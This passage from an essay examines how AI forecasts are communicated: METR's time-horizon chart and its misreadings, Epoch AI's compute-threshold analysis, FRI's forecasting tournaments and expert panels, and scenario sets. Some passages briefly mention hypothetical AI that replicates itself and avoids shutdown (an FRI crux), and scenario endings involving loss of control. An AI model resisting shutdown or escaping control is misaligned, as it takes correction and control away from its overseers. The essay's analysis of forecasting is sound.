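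The trend holds up better than the individual horizons. On LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger people did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

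A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's chart, a model that went from three minutes to 30 would seem to have improved more than it had.

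In January, Kwa thought the slope of the trend and the date when AI would reach a month of human work (167 hours) mattered more than any single horizon. The original trend put that date in 2030. If AI can now do a week of human work and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month around the middle of 2027. METR's extrapolation was too slow, like most of the forecasts that Todd scored.

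### How the chart becomes a claim about AGI

The January 2026 update shows how the chart's meaning changes as people pass it on. METR had added longer tasks and raised its estimate of the recent rate of progress. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, converted this estimate into a tenfold improvement per year, which its opening summary called "suggestive of short (median 3-year) timelines to AGI". The post mentions only further down that the benchmark covers just coding. The summary also predicted that progress would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, which hadn't happened by November.

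In late February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told a general audience that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, a figure that was by then out of date. The article had just explained that the graph assesses software development, but people are likely to repeat the claim about AI in general.

Both writers shortened a long description without inventing anything, but every cut removed something that METR considers important. Most of the evidence in this table comes from METR's website and Kwa's note. The row on marking comes from METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates.

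| What the short version leaves out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter |
| The success rate is 50% | Some work is worth automating only at 98% or more |
| A program marks the answers | Project maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written code that passed one benchmark's tests |
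| The people METR timed were new to the project | Someone who knows the project would need less time |

The first row alone could move a forecast by years. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, that is a lag of about two years. Forecasting AGI also requires an assumption about how long a horizon would amount to AGI, and the AI 2027 forecasters could only guess at that length.

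Careful organisations sometimes omit qualifications too. Epoch AI republishes METR's data, and a line in its *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's horizon as the longest task the model can complete. That description leaves out the success rate, although the method section on the same page includes it.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure how far the chart misleads people about everyday work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their companies, Naam estimated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times higher. METR hadn't measured those higher figures. Naam derived them from the models' scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees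 give to AI may be impossible to do as described. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by conversion error alone, and OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

### Putting the qualifications in the title

Within months, METR (2025) wrote in its August 2025 notes on scientific communication that it regretted not being clearer about the result's limits in places such as the original blog post. Many people had taken the result to apply to all tasks, but METR was confident only about software tasks that a program can score. The paper discussed the limits at length, but few people who see a chart on social media go on to read the paper.

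According to the notes, researchers with a surprising result can promote the conclusion they think is correct, which misleads people if it is wrong, or report only the data, which leaves hurried readers to draw their own conclusions. METR tries to write the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. If it didn't write the short versions, people who knew less about the work would.

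A randomised trial had just tested this approach. METR compared how fast experienced open-source developers worked with and without AI tools. The developers expected AI to speed them up and still believed afterwards that it had, but it slowed them down by 19%. One web summary, *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, repeats this figure with two of its limits: the models dated from early 2025 and the developers were experienced.

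METR's staff had to choose a title for the main graph. "Developers Overestimate Speedup" had stronger evidence, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero. It would also have suited staff who thought that AI was advancing quickly and that the world wasn't ready. They started instead from "AI Slows Down Developers", because the slowdown was a real result and they saw its tension with some of METR's own work, on time horizons, as a reason to report it clearly. They then added as much context as they could to the title and subtitle, since many people would see nothing else.

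This is a good example of keeping a measurement separate from what its authors believe. The account of the discussion comes from METR, but anyone can look at the graph. METR later found a small speed-up, so the slowdown was temporary, or at least specific to those conditions, and it was useful to include "early-2025" in the paper's title.

METR also renamed the time-horizon paper, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Adding "Software" addresses the most common misreading, and readers see the word wherever the new title is cited. But the chart was already famous by then. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

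Kwa's January note and the FAQ on METR's website correct other misreadings. A time horizon isn't how long an AI can work alone, since AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job with an eight-hour day. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over. An AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may then take a person longer to fix.

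METR puts its dated corrections, including the March fix, on the same page as the chart. It also puts its warning about measurements above 16 hours there, which helps far more than a separate note would. But Kwa wrote the note because, ten months after a paper had discussed the limits at length, many people were still overstating the precision of the measurements and drawing conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

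### Measurements and policy advice from the same group

METR does engage with policy. Its *Updates* page lists five responses to US government bodies between 2023 and 2025, including comments on proposed reporting requirements for advanced AI. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on incidents involving AI agents. METR also explained in 2023 why it found "responsible scaling policies" promising. Under these policies, AI companies commit to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.

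METR keeps advice and measurement apart mainly by publishing them as separate documents. Its time-horizon page contains no policy advice, and it lists its policy staff separately from its technical staff. But the *Updates* page mixes submissions to the government with evaluations of new models in one list. This probably does little harm, because readers can tell them apart by their titles.

A harder problem is that METR's policy advice would increase demand for its own work. It recommends safeguards that depend on a model's measured capabilities, and measuring those capabilities is what METR does. METR may well be right about the policy, and a group that believes in measurement would naturally recommend it, but readers of its submissions should know that it has this interest.

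METR's forecasts have a labelling problem similar to that of the title *AI 2027*. METR publishes staff members' speculative work in its *Notes*, apart from its main research. A February 2026 note is titled "A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032". Anyone who sees that title in a search result gets the date without the warning that the collection is rough and speculative. Cotra, who works at METR, avoided this problem by publishing predictions for 2026 on a personal blog, where readers are less likely to mistake them for METR's findings.

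### Epoch AI and the compute threshold

Epoch AI doesn't lobby or recommend policies, but it will point out what a policy would do. Its example is a compute threshold, a rule that applies only to developers who train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. Epoch might estimate how many developers the rule would affect and add that "keeping the scope limited will require elevating the threshold".

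Suppose, for example, that a threshold covers five developers today and everyone's training runs grow fourfold each year. A developer now at one-sixteenth of the threshold will reach it in two years. By then everyone's training runs will be 16 times as large, so lawmakers would have to raise the threshold 16-fold to keep the rule's coverage the same. People who disagree about regulation could still agree on this, because it requires only arithmetic and a forecast.

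Epoch's sentence does a little more than that, because it starts from the goal of keeping the scope limited. Someone who wants broad rules could use the same numbers to write that extending the law to more developers requires leaving the threshold alone. Both sentences are true, but an official who reads only Epoch's could easily take it as advice to raise the threshold.

Epoch could fix this by estimating both about how many developers the rule will cover in two years if the threshold stays where it is, and how much the threshold would have to rise to keep that number at today's level. It could also report how each option would affect the rule's purpose, such as how many highly capable models the rule would not cover. Counting only the affected developers makes the rule look like a burden, even if every number is right.

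Outsiders can easily check that Epoch's reports make no recommendations, but it is harder for them to tell whether a report's choice of consequences is one-sided. Epoch's staff may know better than most people whether a threshold makes sense, but under this rule officials can get that opinion only from staff members as individuals. METR's approach gives governments more help, but readers have to trust that the advice hasn't affected the measurements.

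Neither approach guarantees that a group will report trends well, but Epoch AI did so in its analysis of whether AI progress had sped up. It found an acceleration on three measures and noted that they were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. The speed-up might therefore not be general. Readers can use that result to argue for or against regulation without first separating it from Epoch's opinion.

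### Choosing what to measure

Critics can reply that a group which never recommends anything still directs attention by choosing what to measure. METR's choice has had large effects. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments monitor time horizons. They also suggest that if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, planners should revise any scenario that assumes AGI is far off. Kokotajlo and colleagues changed their forecasts partly because METR's trend had sped up. If METR had become known for measuring AI on nursing or plumbing tasks instead, governments might be monitoring a much slower trend.

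METR is open about the reasons for its choice. It wants to produce evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and it worries that people could lose control of AI. That is a good reason to measure whether AI can do AI research, but it also means that the best-known chart of AI progress comes from a field where AI is unusually strong. Naam adds that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, because a computer can mark them. Companies can also train models on such tasks, as Kwa acknowledges, so these benchmarks may overstate how well AI does elsewhere.

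*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the objection further. It argues that a claim of exponential improvement in AI requires a scale on which each step is an equal amount of capability, as each degree on a thermometer is an equal amount of heat, and that no such scale exists. Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is an example of the problem. This is a strong argument against treating the chart as a measure of intelligence. It matters less to someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do a month-long programming task, because they care about human time itself.

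Sample size is another weak point. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models of 2025. People drew conclusions from those 14 tasks about AGI, competition between the US and China, and which research to fund.

METR's best answer to the objection that its choice of measurements directs attention is what it has measured since. Nobody can measure everything, and leaving AI research unmeasured would also direct attention away from a risk that might be serious. A group can show good faith by measuring things that might contradict its own account and publishing those results as prominently as the others. METR did this in the developer trial and in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),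 whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

The update includes tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated the designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. There are still too few judgement tasks to fit a trend like the one in METR's time horizon plot.

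### Whether readers keep the two apart

No one seems to have directly tested whether leaving out a recommendation helps a forecast reach readers who disagree, and the indirect evidence is mixed. People with opposite views use METR's numbers. Kokotajlo's team calls the trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding, while Naam thinks extrapolations from it are badly wrong but still describes METR's staff as honest and competent. If METR had accompanied its chart with a call for a pause, or for faster development, it would probably have lost one of those readers.

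News coverage suggests that reporters are more likely to repeat a qualification when it is presented as a finding than as a caveat. In February 2026 the limit to software was background information, and the sentence about AI "getting twice as good" left it out. By November METR had measured the weakness on judgement tasks, and both Faisal and Newsroom America put it in their headlines. These are only a few articles, and the November reports drew on careful coverage in MIT Technology Review. Both November reports also said the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when its headline figure was seven.

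METR could run a small experiment to test whether adding "Software" to the chart's title changes how people read it. It could show one group the chart under its old title, "Long Tasks", and another group the chart under "Long Software Tasks", then ask both how soon AI will be able to do an accountant's job. If the answers are the same, the extra word isn't enough, and METR should try adding a second line to the chart for work that AI does badly.

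## Publishing disagreement in numbers: the Forecasting Research Institute

The median is the easiest expert forecast to quote, but it doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Since 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasting, has published the disagreement alongside the median. It has paid people with opposing views to try to persuade one another, looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, and checked whose forecasts were more accurate.

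### One milestone, two dates

A survey that FRI didn't run provides the clearest example of what a median can hide. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the forecasts of 2,778 AI researchers, collected in October 2023. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

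An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet in all three surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for tasks. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economics, since full automation of labour would require companies to deploy the technology as well as invent it. The wording of the questions doesn't support this explanation, because both told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

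The questions differed in other ways. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. Perhaps people find it harder to imagine a machine replacing the last surgeon than one doing "every task", but the survey can't confirm that.

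A second change of wording affected the forecasts. Half the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. For the question about tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34, so the 2047 figure combines forecasts of roughly 2040 and 2057.

Combining the answers hides more of the disagreement. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. They also drew a confidence band around the average. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because, as they point out, more people had answered, not because opinions had converged. Anyone who took the band for the range of expert opinion would think the respondents nearly agreed. To guard against this, Grace and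 colleagues plotted a random sample of individual curves behind the average, and these vary widely.

### Four months of argument

FRI's first large project tested whether people who disagreed this much could persuade one another. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, wrote down their reasons, and then worked in teams to revise their forecasts and reasons.

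FRI couldn't wait until 2100 to pay participants for accuracy, so it offered one bonus for writing persuasive reasons and another for accurately predicting what other participants would forecast. The second bonus rewards people for understanding views they don't share, though it might also pull their forecasts towards the average.

The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

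Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners do, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

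Participants commenting under FRI's announcement offered more mundane explanations for why so few minds changed. Much of the debate took place in comment threads, where one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the argument in the meantime. Another had wanted to set up calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is good evidence that a long written exchange between busy strangers changes few minds, but weaker evidence that argument in general can't change them.

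FRI also surveyed the public and found a much larger wording effect than the one in Grace's survey. People who gave the risk of human extinction as a percentage had a median of 5%. People who gave it as odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, had a median of one in 15 million. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible. Even so, the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% looks small next to this effect, and some of it could come from how each group is used to expressing small chances.

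### How to score a crux

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up project, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting, and taking part in online discussion and video calls, while the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

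The two groups still disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

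The project's main aim was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. To score one, each participant estimates the chance that the answer will be yes, the risk of catastrophe if it is, and the risk if it isn't.

One score measures how much a single person would learn. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant puts the risk at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The two must average out to the current forecast:

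(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%

Otherwise, the participant would already expect to end up with a different forecast and should adopt it now. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, can measure the amount learned. It is zero for someone who is certain and one bit for someone at 50%. A forecast of 25% has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Learning the answer to this crux would reduce that to 0.77 bits on average, removing about 5% of the uncertainty. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. At least half the participants in each group had a question that would remove 5–10% of their uncertainty or more.

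A different score measures how much of the gap between two people the answer would close. Suppose the crux is whether evaluators will find a dangerous capability in an AI model by 2030, and two people give these invented numbers:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find it | 50% | 10% | – |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Risk if they find it | 28% | 4.6% | 23.4 |
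| Risk if they don't | 12% | 0.6% | 11.4 |

If the true chance of a positive finding is 30%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap afterwards is (0.3 × 23.4) + (0.7 × 11.4), or 15 points. Resolving the crux would narrow the 19-point gap by four points on average, although a positive finding would widen it to 23.4 points.

All of that narrowing comes from the first row. If both people gave the finding the same chance, the expected gap would stay the same, provided the worried forecaster stayed the more worried of the two either way. Each person's possible later forecasts average out to their current one, so the possible gaps average out to the current gap. Two people who expect the same things to happen by 2030 can therefore learn a lot from what happens, but they can't expect their forecasts to end up closer together.

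The best real crux, which was close to the invented one, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by around 5%. AI's effect on the economy and progress in many AI capabilities, which people argue about constantly, were weaker cruxes.

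The project did much better at locating the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing.

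Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Here the participants disagreed mostly about theories. The worried group gave weight to multi-step arguments about what a more intelligent species does to a less intelligent one, while the sceptics doubted such arguments and assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The two groups were closer on values than their numbers suggest. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A minister who saw only "20% against 0.12%" would not know that any sceptic held this view.

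Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. This sensitivity to peers means that FRI's published forecasts could influence the ones it collects next.

### Who turned out to be right

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

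| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The observed score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less wrong on all four, but across all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were further off on clean technology. They had expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. FRI also found that participants with better short-run scores didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, so the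 experts' better results on those four questions don't show that they were right to worry more about extinction.

The work on cruxes helps to explain this. If the two sides mainly disagree about what happens after AI surpasses people, a test score from 2024 has little bearing on their disagreement. The four surprises about AI are also much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, since three of them were on tests of language models. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

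The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. For a reader who wants one number, the median is therefore still a better choice than the forecast of the most impressive-looking participant. But a simple extrapolation of the current trend also beat the individual forecasts, and the median was no more accurate than that.

Other forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which the median forecast came close on most benchmarks. Those forecasters were looking one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were looking two or three years ahead and finished before ChatGPT came out.

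### A panel that keeps answering

FRI's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in the summer of 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The same people answer a new set of forecasting questions roughly every month and explain their answers. The first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 1.7 million words of these explanations.

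In that paper, FRI measured how much of the spread in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and how much came from disagreement between experts. If one expert forecasts a date of 2035 and another 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years, their combined forecast has a variance of 50. Half of this is each expert's own uncertainty (5² = 25), and half is disagreement, since each date is five years from the midpoint (again 5² = 25). FRI found about the same split among its experts, so around half the variation would remain even if they settled every disagreement.

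FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts on the panel, so trusting one profession over the others won't resolve the experts' disagreement. The larger divide is between the panel and the public, who expected less progress in about 70% of forecasts, according to a summary of the institute's launch post.

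FRI surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so it can also track whether their views change. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.36 points to 0.17. Nobody had paid them to persuade each other this time, and the most likely cause is that they had all watched nine more months of AI progress. The public's answers barely changed, and their gap with the experts' grew.

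Superforecasters are no longer reliably the sceptics, either. In the same survey, in April and May 2026, their median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Both groups still expected too little progress in the 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. METR published a measurement close to their forecasts before the survey closed. Todd, who sits on the panel, found a larger error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above every group's average, but AI had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

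For AGI, FRI reported a median expert forecast of 2050. This date is conditional on most LEAP panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, these forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Interpolating between the published quartiles of 2039 and 2065 suggests that the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The post also defines AGI in the text as a system that beats 90% of professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost, but a footnote sets a harder test, which is to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. The experience of Grace and colleagues suggests that this difference could affect the forecasts.

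The two latest surveys relied more on conditional forecasts. FRI described a slow and a rapid version of AI progress to 2030 and requested forecasts for each. These median expert forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, whose survey ended in July 2026:

| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
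|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46bn | $70bn |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Splitting the forecasts this way removes some of the disagreement about speed from the answers. The remaining disagreement is easier to see in the forecasters' written reasons. On catastrophe, FRI reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a large one. Governments can do something about that disagreement, but a median of 10% would not have revealed it.

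### The question that nobody quite asked

One of LEAP's first questions shows how easily a forecast about disagreement can be misreported. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on a web forum, noticed that the experts hadn't estimated this. titotal, who had also found errors in the *AI 2027* timeline model, worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

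The panellists had forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose someone believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The expected share is then:

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%) = 36%

Nobody can therefore tell now what each answer meant. An honest expert who believed 23% could have answered 36%, while one who answered 23% might have believed something lower or misread the question, as one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing.

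FRI chose the odd wording so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may still argue over whether progress was rapid, but FRI will be able to count the panel's votes. After the criticism, it corrected the report but maintained that its main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal suggested asking panellists what they believed as well as for a forecast that could be scored, which would have taken them perhaps another minute.

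Bouchard also objected that panellists had to divide their forecasts among the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, with no option for anything slower. The slow scenario already included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Anyone who thought even that scenario far-fetched would have appeared in the results as expecting it.

Disagreement can also be left out of a summary after FRI has measured it. A later survey concerned when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in how they come across, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the blog post about the survey left out nuance from the full report. Most readers and journalists will see only the post.

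### What readers do with disagreement

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, giving a numerical range did little harm to readers' trust, which forecasters sometimes worry they will lose if they show how unsure they are. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on topics such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words.

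Reporting disagreement between experts seems to do more harm than reporting numerical uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice reviewed experiments of this kind in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020) and found that error ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none, while reports that scientists disagreed tended to have negative ones. Aklin and Urpelainen found in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014) that even modest dissent among scientists made Americans less willing to support environmental measures.

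If AI forecasts work the same way, FRI would lose little by publishing quartiles, but some people may dismiss both figures in a headline such as "experts say 3%, superforecasters say 0.38%". That would be a mistake, since even the lower figure is a chance of about one in 260 that everyone dies.

Some loss of trust would be deserved, though. A story that dwells on dissenters misinforms people about climate change because scientists largely agree on it, but experts don't agree on AGI. A reader who trusts the 2047 forecast less after hearing about the 2116 one has understood the survey better. It would be better to measure success by whether people can say afterwards what the experts disagree about. FRI could test this by showing half of the 1,400 members of the public on its panel the median alone and the other half the median with the main reasons on each side.

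### Who isn't on the panel

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast interview, FRI's research director said the tournament was meant to make people's starting points clear, so that readers could compare their own views with each group's. This works for readers whose views resemble some group's, so it depends on who FRI invites and who agrees to spend weeks estimating the probability of existential catastrophes.

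About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose that staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the later collaboration, helped to find its worried participants. Recruiting this way makes sense for studying a particular group of worried people, but their median of 20% can't represent what AI experts in general believe.

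FRI has since recruited more widely. LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, and for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) FRI and several universities collected forecasts from 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. This brings in people with professional reasons to doubt that capable AI would quickly transform an economy, but not critics like Barkett, who object to how the whole subject is framed. Someone who thinks "AGI" is a confused idea has no probability to give and would sensibly leave the question blank.

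Geography is another gap. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who were already keen survey participants, weighted to represent the United States. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America, so location can matter even among specialists. It probably matters more for a question like LEAP's on deaths from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered with AI would save many lives soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. A doctor running a clinic in rural Nigeria would know better than most of the panel whether those forecasters are right.

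## Publishing several scenarios: AI futures, epidemics and the Bank of England

FRI asked its panel what would happen if AI progress were slow and if it were rapid. Scenario sets go further by describing several futures in detail, so that readers can prepare for more than one. Publishers of these sets differ in how they use numbers. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives no probabilities for its five scenarios. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub didn't say how likely its scenarios were, but gave detailed probabilities for what would happen within each. The Bank of England publishes a central projection with alternatives, and its policymakers explain in words which way they lean.

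### Five AI futures from nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre, a think tank, wrote its scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It introduces them with two variables. The first is whether AI that automates research leads to fast progress towards general-purpose agents, or progress is gradual and levels off in narrower systems. The second is whether one dominant actor or many competing actors develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

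| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies deploy capable agents and tighten their hold on the market | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
| Arms race | State-backed AI projects compete | Multipolar world; Hot war |
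| Take-off | AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

The two variables are a guide for readers. With two values each, they would give four scenarios rather than five, and the set came from a longer process that the Centre for Future Generations describes on a separate methodology page. Staff listed 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, the answer on automated research is yes if AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast, and the answer on an international agreement is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits.

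Nine such questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. Staff went through pairs and triplets of answers and threw out combinations that they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, an American developer can't be a year ahead of everyone if the leading Chinese developer is less than a year behind it. Staff then grouped the remaining combinations into ten stories and revised them with 20 experts, excluding anyone who worked directly for industry.

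In the Centre's first draft, the arms race led to acute conflict. Some expert reviewers thought that rival states might instead settle into a long, measured competition, so the Centre published both endings. The reviewers also included Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project and a researcher from Epoch AI, and the Centre used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper bound. The Take-off scenario is therefore not independent support for *AI 2027*, even if the two seem similar.

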